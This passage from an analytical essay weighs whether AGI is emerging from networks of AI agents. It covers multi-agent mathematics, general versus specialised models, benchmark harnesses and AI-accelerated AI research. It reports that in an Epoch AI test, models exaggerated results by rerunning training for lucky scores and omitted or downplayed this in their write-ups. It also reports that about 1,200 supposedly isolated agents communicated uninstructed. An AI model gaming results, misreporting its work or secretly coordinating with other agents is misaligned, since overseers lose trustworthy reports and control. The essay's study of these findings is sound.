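The success was probably due to some combination of the model, the amount of computation, the messages between agents and the researchers' help. The agents all ran on one unreleased general-purpose model, which OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and partway through the company switched them to a version that had been trained further. No one is known to have published a comparison with a single agent, so it is unclear how much the number of agents mattered.

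A direct comparison with a single agent would be nearly impossible, because an agent that wrote 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion. A more practical test would be to run 10,000 copies of the model that could not exchange messages or ideas. Only one copy would need to succeed, since a computer can check a proof. If one did, the original agents had not needed to interact. If the isolated copies kept failing where connected ones succeeded, that would be strong evidence that interaction helped. The experiment would be expensive, however. OpenAI executives put the cost of the original effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

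The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that their proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into a flow that broke down. The prize problem required the outside force to be smooth, but the force in their construction was not. The agents made the force smooth.

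The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also made progress with this strategy, without thousands of agents. By 22 August, they had used several AI models to obtain a computer-checked proof of a related Euler result. A rumour about their work prompted OpenAI to begin its own.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) think a society needs many members who have their own objectives, make their own decisions, follow shared rules and interact over time. The Navier–Stokes team would not meet this standard, because its agents all served one goal. They say no true society of agents exists yet. Moltbook has enough agents, but outsiders can't see the instructions behind them and so can't easily tell whose objectives they pursue.

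The population that looked most like a society therefore achieved very little together, while the one that achieved the most was more like a research department with human managers. This counts somewhat against the idea that AGI will emerge from unplanned interaction. EinsteinArena is a partial exception, since its agents chose when to contribute, but people had selected the problems and built the scoring system.

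The Navier–Stokes team is not a good example of patchwork AGI either, because its members were not specialists. Their achievement shows that a very large team can solve an extraordinarily hard problem, but it is little evidence for breadth, which is step 4 of the argument.

### The superorganism forecast

According to a forecast posted online in April 2025, "AI superorganisms" would begin to replace small, hand-arranged teams of agents in August 2025. These swarms of up to millions of agents would pursue aims chosen by people but adapt their own structure with little supervision. Separate swarms would begin to cooperate deliberately in early 2026, and by early 2027 AI would have more influence over civilisation than people did.

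The forecast was right that companies would soon use thousands of agents on one problem, but it was too early and mostly wrong about how this would happen. Moltbook was large and opened within the period the forecast gave for the first swarms, but its agents had no common aim, and people were prompting many of them. The Navier–Stokes team had the size and the ability, but it came more than a year after August 2025, and people made several of the most important decisions about its structure. The best example of agents organising themselves comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another although nobody had told them to.

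Two of the forecast's more specific claims have held up poorly. It said that swarms would not need better individual models, but OpenAI began its effort partly because its new model was so much better than the last. It also expected AI without access to the open internet to fall behind, but OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium problem, and OpenAI says it kept them isolated, with a stored copy of the internet to read.

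The prediction about cooperation between swarms has fared a little better. EinsteinArena's agents had different owners and still built on one another's work, but they were individual entrants, not swarms. The prediction about AI's influence has a few months left, but it will be hard to score even then because the forecast included no way to measure influence over a civilisation.

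## Whether today's systems are specialised at all

The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem all ran on one general-purpose model, and most teams in the smaller experiments also consisted of copies of a single model. This counts against the argument that AGI is already forming out of specialised systems, because its first premise is that today's systems are specialised.

### How one model took over many jobs

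In the mid-2010s, a company that wanted to translate contracts, answer customers' questions and complete its programmers' code needed three systems, none of which could do another's task. Engineers trained the translator on sentences paired with their translations, the question-answering system on questions paired with passages that contained the answers, and the code system on programs.

A language model learns from all these kinds of text at once. To predict the next sentence of a bilingual web page, it has to develop some ability to translate. Predicting a reply on a help forum takes some knowledge of the answer, and predicting the line after a programmer's comment takes some ability to program. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that people can ask for what they want.

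Larger models tend to pick up more skills. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Translation is the field where general models have gone furthest in overtaking specialised systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, compared 60 systems and had professional annotators mark the errors. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. Automatic scoring had ranked the translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, reports that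 dedicated engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task.

Specialised translation systems still exist, but many are now general models that developers have adapted for translation. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes one for 46 languages, which its developers made by further training Gemma 3, Google's general model. They found it competitive with Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro.

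Matthew Barnett used invented prices in 2023 to explain the economics of adapting a general model. Suppose training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, while training one general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate systems and $1.009 trillion with the general model. Barnett still expected specialised models, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once adapted. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort, a contest in which entrants shrink general models for translation to save storage, memory and time.

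Specialised systems probably still lead where the data are not mainly text. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from structures that biologists had measured. AI weather models learn from decades of atmospheric records. Text about proteins or storms is a poor substitute for these data. But a general model can call a specialised program, much as the language model in Biomni calls its biomedical tools.

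Some of today's AI systems are specialised, but the ones people now use for the widest range of work are not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a single model as the best available at browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. If that model is one component of a network, much of the network's breadth existed before the components interacted. AGI might still be forming gradually, but it would be doing so largely inside the models.

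### One system or millions

General models also make it harder to count systems. Barnett credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the prediction was wrong in the sense that mattered. Millions of copies of GPT-4 were running, he said, but even people who expected a single superintelligence had always assumed it would copy itself. He thought the question was how much the copies differed from one another.

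Kokotajlo judged whether today's systems are specialised by looking at their values, memories, internal conflict and modularity. Copies of GPT-4 had the same values, apart from whatever their prompts added, and the same memories, since an upgrade reached all of them. They had no factions, and he thought a single human arguably had more internal conflict than ChatGPT. On modularity, he saw three big laboratories with three big models, rather than the world Drexler had described, in which services combine like the products of different companies.

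Barnett accepted the point about memories and agreed that GPT-4 was less modular than Drexler's model suggested. But he thought prompts could change a copy's values significantly. He also thought it was speculative to say there were no factions, because nobody had watched groups of GPT-4s try to coordinate. And general ability need not prevent specialisation, since a human assistant can do almost anything and people still divide their work into separate jobs. He had used "unified entity" to mean something that acts as one, as a brain does with its billions of neurons, and the copies of GPT-4 pursued no plan together.

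Kokotajlo replied that Barnett had retreated to a claim easier to defend. He conceded that millions of differently trained versions, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast. He didn't expect this to happen, except perhaps among smaller models, and offered to bet on the question.

By 2026, memory had changed the most. Agents now keep notes and work for days, but one copy usually learns what another has found only if somebody arranges it. Copies therefore start out identical but diverge as they work, which may be why carrying ideas between the Navier–Stokes groups was useful. They don't necessarily diverge much, since thirty debating copies of Qwen were worth barely more than one independent agent.

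Prompts still account for most of the visible differences in what copies of a model try to do. The Navier–Stokes groups that worked towards opposite answers were doing different parts of one job rather than acting as rival factions. The supposedly isolated agents that METR investigated coordinated in a way Barnett had not yet seen in 2023, and their behaviour does not support the idea that copies tend to split into factions.

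Kokotajlo's three laboratories, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, still dominate the hardest tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores between 97% and 100% for the best models they released in October and November 2026. No other company's model from those months reached 6%, though differences in harness may explain part of the gap. A very modular collection of tools now surrounds these few models, but most of the tools have little intelligence of their own.

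Kokotajlo's way of counting seems better for assessing the risk from a flaw in a model, because every copy has the same flaw. Barnett's is more useful for working out how much separate work the copies are doing. Whichever method is used, an agent that runs on Astra and handles only tax returns has a specialised job but still has general abilities, like a solicitor who spends a year working only on leases.

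### Whether narrow skills add up to general intelligence

A model that does many jobs might still be a bundle of narrow skills. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models are like this and think it counts against calling them intelligent. One of those colleagues is Melanie Mitchell, who revived Dreyfus's objection about the monkey in the tree.

"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. Both depend on coarse-graining, a physics term for describing something more simply by leaving out details that aren't needed to predict it. An economist, for example, can discuss a recession in terms of prices and unemployment without following every shopper. A system has an emergent capability if such a simplified description forms inside it and lets it do a task. It has emergent intelligence if it can adapt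 a few of these descriptions to a very wide range of problems with little effort.

Krakauer and colleagues' main example is the inverse square law, by which a force or a sound becomes four times weaker at twice the distance. Physicists have used this one idea for gravity, electricity, light and acoustics. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't use any of them for a new purpose. A gifted mathematician, they say, is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". People can also grasp a new task from a sentence or two of explanation, whereas a monkey needs long training by trial and error. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues thought nobody had shown the same kind of sudden internal reorganisation in a language model.

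In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. He describes an experiment in which participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, so the solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Before seeing the problem, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending the parts along different roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 people then found the solution.

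Experts do little better than other people on unfamiliar tasks. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists are no quicker than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a position if the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones did. Kilov infers that experts look flexible mainly because they have learned many separate patterns.

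He concludes that if we call such people intelligent, we should say the same of an "archipelago of experts", meaning millions of specialised AI modules with no unifying principles. AGI might therefore already be emerging as narrow capabilities accumulate. This is one of the most direct defences of the claim that specialised systems are the first stage of AGI, and it doesn't depend on the modules producing anything new by interacting.

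Kilov also suggests that scientists who make several great discoveries may simply be lucky. He says that if ten thousand people each toss a coin twenty times, about ten will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which helps his point, since luck produces more people who look like geniuses than he thought.

The tumour experiment supports him less than it first appears to. In one version, everyone who was told to use the story as a hint solved the problem, and in another, 76% of those told to use it found at least part of the solution. People are bad at noticing an analogy, but many can use one once somebody points it out. This is close to the ability Krakauer and colleagues emphasise.

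Kilov's argument has a larger gap. A neurologist's knowledge may be narrow, but she acquired it with a general ability to learn, and she could have become a cardiologist instead. Drexler distinguishes learning from competence, and Kilov's evidence is about competence. It doesn't show that a collection of competences can do without the ability to learn new ones, because somebody would still have to build a new module for any task the existing ones don't cover.

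But Krakauer and colleagues count solving problems with little energy as part of intelligence, which most definitions of AGI don't require. A machine that did every job people do, but wasted energy doing it, would fall short of their standard and still be AGI by OpenAI's definition.

### What the test is measuring

ARC-AGI-3 bears on this dispute because its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so ready-made skills shouldn't be enough. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. With its reasoning preserved, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This looks quite efficient, except in energy use. That run cost more than $17,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

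How well Astra did overall depends on what surrounded it. ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Some reports give the higher score as 99.9%, the best result with the adapter, and others as 98.6%, the result at maximum effort. The fairer comparison is between 98.6% and 62.7%, a gap of about 36 points.

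The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh after every action because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

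This also explains why Astra's score depended heavily on effort in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra kept its plan between moves, so it didn't need much reasoning before each one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard harness in reply to OpenAI because a common setup allows fair comparisons between companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. These are reasonable arguments, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. But the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapter can't play the games and contains no knowledge of them, and it gives back to the model what the model had already worked out.

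*事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, proposes measuring a model's ability the way biologists measure traits. Organisms with the same genes develop differently in different conditions, so biologists plot a trait across a range of environments. A model's ability could likewise be plotted with and without memory, search or tools. Such a plot would be more informative than a single score, although somebody would still have to decide which environments are fair.

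The unit of measurement matters because it can determine whether a system looks like a network or a single model. An adapter is more like a notebook than a colleague, so nobody would say that the pair's 36-point lead over its best member is an enormous collective gain, though it would look like one if the adapter counted as a member of a team. The opposite mistake is to credit one model with everything its company's models can do. AGI Society points out that Astra, for example, did not find the Navier–Stokes proof itself.

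ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. A general model made these specialised components when it needed them. This is a small version of Drexler's service for making services, except that here the general ability came before the specialised components.

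### Voices inside one model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They argue that these models do better partly because each model's reasoning resembles a debate between people with different personalities and expertise. Two of the researchers, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also wrote the *Science* essay that counts such reasoning as part of an intelligence explosion already under way.

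Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and several ordinary models worked through 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four conversational behaviours in their reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger.

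Gemini also estimated how many voices each piece of reasoning contained. It found five in one chemistry problem, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested this method on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show that Gemini can recognise one person thinking aloud, who may also say things like "Wait, that can't be right".

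To test whether the conversational style causes better answers, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 while it solved arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. When the researchers strengthened a pattern of activity that tends to occur with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", the model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

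This is good evidence that the surprise pattern affects reasoning, but weaker evidence that conversation affects it. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about 4 points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often. Perhaps surprise helps mainly because it interrupts a bad line of thought, whether or not anything like a second speaker appears.

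In another experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct, properly formatted answers. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. Its reasoning also came to include more questions and more disagreement between its different voices, although they had rewarded neither. Attempts to reconcile the voices' views increased little.

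The researchers also showed some models worked examples before this training. One group saw dialogues between several characters, and another saw the same problems solved in monologues. After 40 steps of training, the Qwen model shown dialogues was right about 38% of the time, against 28% for the one shown monologues. With a small Llama model, the gap grew to 40% against 18% by step 150. A Qwen model shown no examples eventually caught up with the one shown dialogues, so in that case the dialogues mostly saved time. The dialogues may have taught the models to doubt and correct themselves, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with monologues that contain just as many doubts and corrections.

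Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. By Kokotajlo's tests it is one system, because the voices share the same weights, can all read everything the others write, and can't keep a secret or leave. "Society" seems to describe how the text is organised well, and it may help engineers design better training, but it isn't evidence of a network of specialists inside the model.

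The study may even weaken the case for building such networks. If a model can learn to disagree with itself usefully, its developers gain less by connecting it to copies that disagree with it. This would fit Bertalanič and Fortuna's finding that debate did no better than reconsidering alone.

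## AI systems speeding up AI research

Step 5 of the argument is that the process contributes to its own growth. AI research is the natural place to look for this, because when an AI system helps people build a better one, they can use the better one to help build the next.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

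His conclusion needs another premise, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If each new machine is twice as good at design but the next improvement is four times as hard to find, each generation takes twice as long as the one before, and there is no intelligence explosion.

Good's machine is also generally intelligent from the start, so in his account AGI precedes the explosion. The gradual-emergence view requires a loop that starts with systems that are not yet general and makes them general, which Good's reasoning doesn't cover. If a system surpasses people at only half of the design work, people still do the other half, and they may work no faster than before.

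The loop in 2026 is partial in this way. It runs through many tools, people and companies, and, as in Drexler's account, no system has to rewrite itself.

### Going round the loop

Researchers at an AI company who want their next model to make fewer mistakes in long spreadsheets need code for their experiments, and their current model can write most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. In a securities filing that October, the company said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September.

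At Google DeepMind, AI writes over 75% of production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

The researchers then run experiments, perhaps training small models with different settings to see which handles spreadsheets best. AI is very good at some of this work. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that, in a test of making code run faster, Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up and skilled people a fourfold one. AI can also complete much longer tasks on its own than it could in 2022. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, cites METR's estimates that GPT-3.5 in 2022 succeeded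 half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 did so on tasks that take about 12 hours.

Anthropic compared Claude's choices of what to try next with those of its researchers at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Other reports say that Claude beat the researcher in those cases. Beating the researchers 64% of the time would make Claude the better judge, but only agreeing with them that often would mean it chose differently in more than a third of cases, without showing whose choice was right.

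AI systems can also generate training data for the next model. For example, a current model can create thousands of spreadsheets with questions about them, and an ordinary program can check the sums. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI at Google DeepMind generates training data and helps to design models, tune their settings and debug them.

Evaluation comes next, and a model may do some of that too. If the grading model scores confident answers above correct ones, the company may train its next model to give confident wrong answers, then use that model as a grader. People can check the grading against problems with known answers, but good tests are getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

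AI has a smaller part in designing the chips that models run on. Google has used AlphaChip, a specialised program, to arrange the components of its AI chips, though other researchers have disputed how much better it is than existing software. In 2025 Google described AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses language models to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for a future chip and made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Speeding up one part of AI research likewise tends to do little for the other parts. A better chip design also has to be manufactured before anyone can train a model on it.

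Finally, the company trains the new model, and its researchers start using it for the next round. Counting releases can overstate how many times this loop has run. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, but Faisal reports that each made a different trade-off between speed and depth. They look more like products of much the same research than successive generations that each helped to make the next.

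### How much time automation saves

Suppose AI takes over a share p of the work of AI research and does it in no time at all, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that took one year now takes 1 − p years, so the speed-up is at most:

1 / (1 − p)

If AI systems instantly did the tasks that now take up 26% of research time, and the rest took as long as before, research would become about 1.35 times as fast. If those tasks took up 90% of the time, it would become ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about computers with many processors.

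AI takes some time to do its share of the work, p. If it does that share s times as fast as people did, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − p + p/s). The table compares the speed-up when AI's work is instant with the speed-up when it takes a quarter of the time people took.

| Share of work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI takes no time | Speed-up if AI is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 |
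| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.9 |

In the formula, p is the share of the original research time that AI takes over, not the share of code it writes. Suppose that writing code took 30% of the research time. If AI takes over nine-tenths of that work, p is 27% and research becomes at most 1.37 times as fast. So the claim that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code is compatible with a modest speed-up.

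Measuring p properly would require a list of everything AI researchers do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is a first attempt at one. It divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are judgements, and calculating p from them would also require knowing how long each task takes.

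The formula assumes that the remaining work doesn't grow. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours and AI now does 26 hours of that work, but people need ten hours to check it. The project takes 84 hours, and the speed-up falls from 1.35 to 1.19. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A shortage of computing power has a similar effect. If a researcher has to wait a week for chips, having AI write the experiment in a minute barely shortens the project.

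Other factors could make the true speed-up larger than the formula allows. AI may help people finish the work they still lead in less time. It can also make new kinds of work worthwhile, such as testing two hundred variants of an idea when a person would have had the patience to test only five.

Anthropic has described three possible futures for its research. In the one it thinks it is heading towards, a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, while people still choose the direction. By the formula, a hundredfold gain requires AI to take over 99% of the work, and a thousandfold gain requires 99.9%. With a thousandfold gain, people would have to choose the direction in about a thousandth of the time that research now takes.

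### The condition for runaway growth

As long as people do a fixed share of AI research, that share limits how much AI can speed it up. If people do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times as fast. Runaway growth therefore requires AI to take over practically all of the work. Even then, it depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they become harder to find.

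Most discussions of AI speeding up AI research focus on software, because companies can change software much faster than they can build chip factories. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as reducing the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, through better algorithms or data. Halving that computation counts as doubling software performance.

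Let r be the number of times software performance doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling software performance doubles the rate of research. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much work as the one before, but the AI researchers work 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

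Let r be the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is exactly 1, every doubling of performance takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each takes less time, and progress becomes runaway, accelerating until something else limits it.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. If the first doubling of effort takes six months and r is 1.2, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. If r is 0.4, the second takes nine months and the third nearly fourteen. They think an explosion is more likely than not, but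 their range also includes a loop that gradually slows down.

They don't think growth would actually become infinite. Software can't improve forever on the same chips, and they expect r to fall as software approaches its limits.

Estimating r from the past is hard because researchers were also getting more computing power every year. Some of the improvements that seem to come from extra researchers may have come from extra experiments. If AI companies had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for results, and progress would be slower than the historical r implies. Better software would let them run each experiment with less computing power, but perhaps not enough to make up for the shortage of chips. This uncertainty is one of the main reasons people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about whether it would cause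 an intelligence explosion.

### What the companies have measured

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of the growing use of AI in AI research. Some people see it as evidence that fully automated research is coming, while others see a mundane extension of the software tools researchers already use. The companies' figures give some support to both views.

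Anthropic has published the largest figures. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This measure is closer to the p in the formula than any count of code. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so the result depends partly on how generous those ratings are. Work that Claude leads under supervision can also still take up people's time.

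With p at 26%, the formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. This is consistent with Anthropic's Risk Report from that month. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

Other figures from Anthropic are much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, its engineers produced over 45 times as much code per person per day as in 2024. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output about fourfold. Neither figure measures the speed of research. Engineers can write 45 times as much code without learning 45 times as much from it, especially now that throwaway tests take almost no effort to write. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps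 them. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

Google's evidence seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt, Google attributed Argon's above-trend results to more computing power and organisational investment. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that Argon reached neither of the thresholds Google has set for automating and accelerating AI research, and estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027.

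On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases. This does not quite contradict the October finding. Kavukcuoglu used the phrase for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and Faisal notes that he did not claim the loop ran on its own. AI could help with many parts of a project without making the whole much faster, as the formula suggests. The situation may also have changed after October. But the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes another, because it came from a formal assessment and Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of the effect.

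If AI were speeding up research a great deal, models should be improving faster. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability, and the best score on it has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Scores for models that don't reason at length before answering have risen by 6 points a year. So progress did accelerate, but only once, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* connects the change to several developments within a few months of each other, including reasoning models and more training by trial and reward. Another index, built from a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

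The acceleration came in late 2024, well before AI wrote most of the code at these companies, which makes it hard to credit to AI speeding up its own development. Progress on the index has not obviously sped up again since. But improvements may have been getting harder to find, in which case AI's help could be what has kept progress steady. Spending has also grown quickly. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and nobody outside the companies can easily separate the effect of more computing power from that of better research. The index is therefore evidence against a large acceleration so far, but not against AI contributing a good deal.

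The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, interprets the evidence more boldly. It forecasts when AI will reach a stage it calls Automated Coder, at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for this from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly again. Reaching this stage would not necessarily make engineers unnecessary, since a company could value AI more than its engineers and still have work for them.

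In November 2026 the group went much further. Its latest update gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. This estimate could be right even though Google found no significant acceleration, since companies have different models and use them differently. But if the forecast depends mainly on one laboratory, an error in the estimate for that laboratory could make the forecast wrong.

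### Whether AI can do the original part

As AI takes over more of the research, automating the remaining work speeds it up more. Going from 0% to 26% automated makes research 1.35 times as fast, while going from 90% to 95% doubles its speed. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends heavily on whether it can do the parts that people still do, such as having ideas and deciding which are worth pursuing.

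*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can do AI research on their own. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to do everything from having the idea to analysing the results.

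Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for the extra training time and excluding improvements that came from luck, the researchers lowered the figure to 15%, and they think Sol achieved even this by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

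Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Both acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described some runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A company that used such a researcher would have to check everything it reported, which would reduce the speed-up.

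Newer models did better, though probably because they had already learned about the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. It searched the code for the method's initials but didn't mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so they also had difficulty implementing a known idea.

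The percentages don't show how hard the test is. The human method was a published success, whereas most attempts to invent a better training method presumably never lead to a paper. Two good researchers given the same 3,000 hours and instructions by Epoch might well have failed too. A fair comparison would need a group of people who attempt the task without knowing whether it will work. Two models and one invention are also a very small sample, and Owen and Bye themselves stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

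In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were still unpublished, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results and rejected both.

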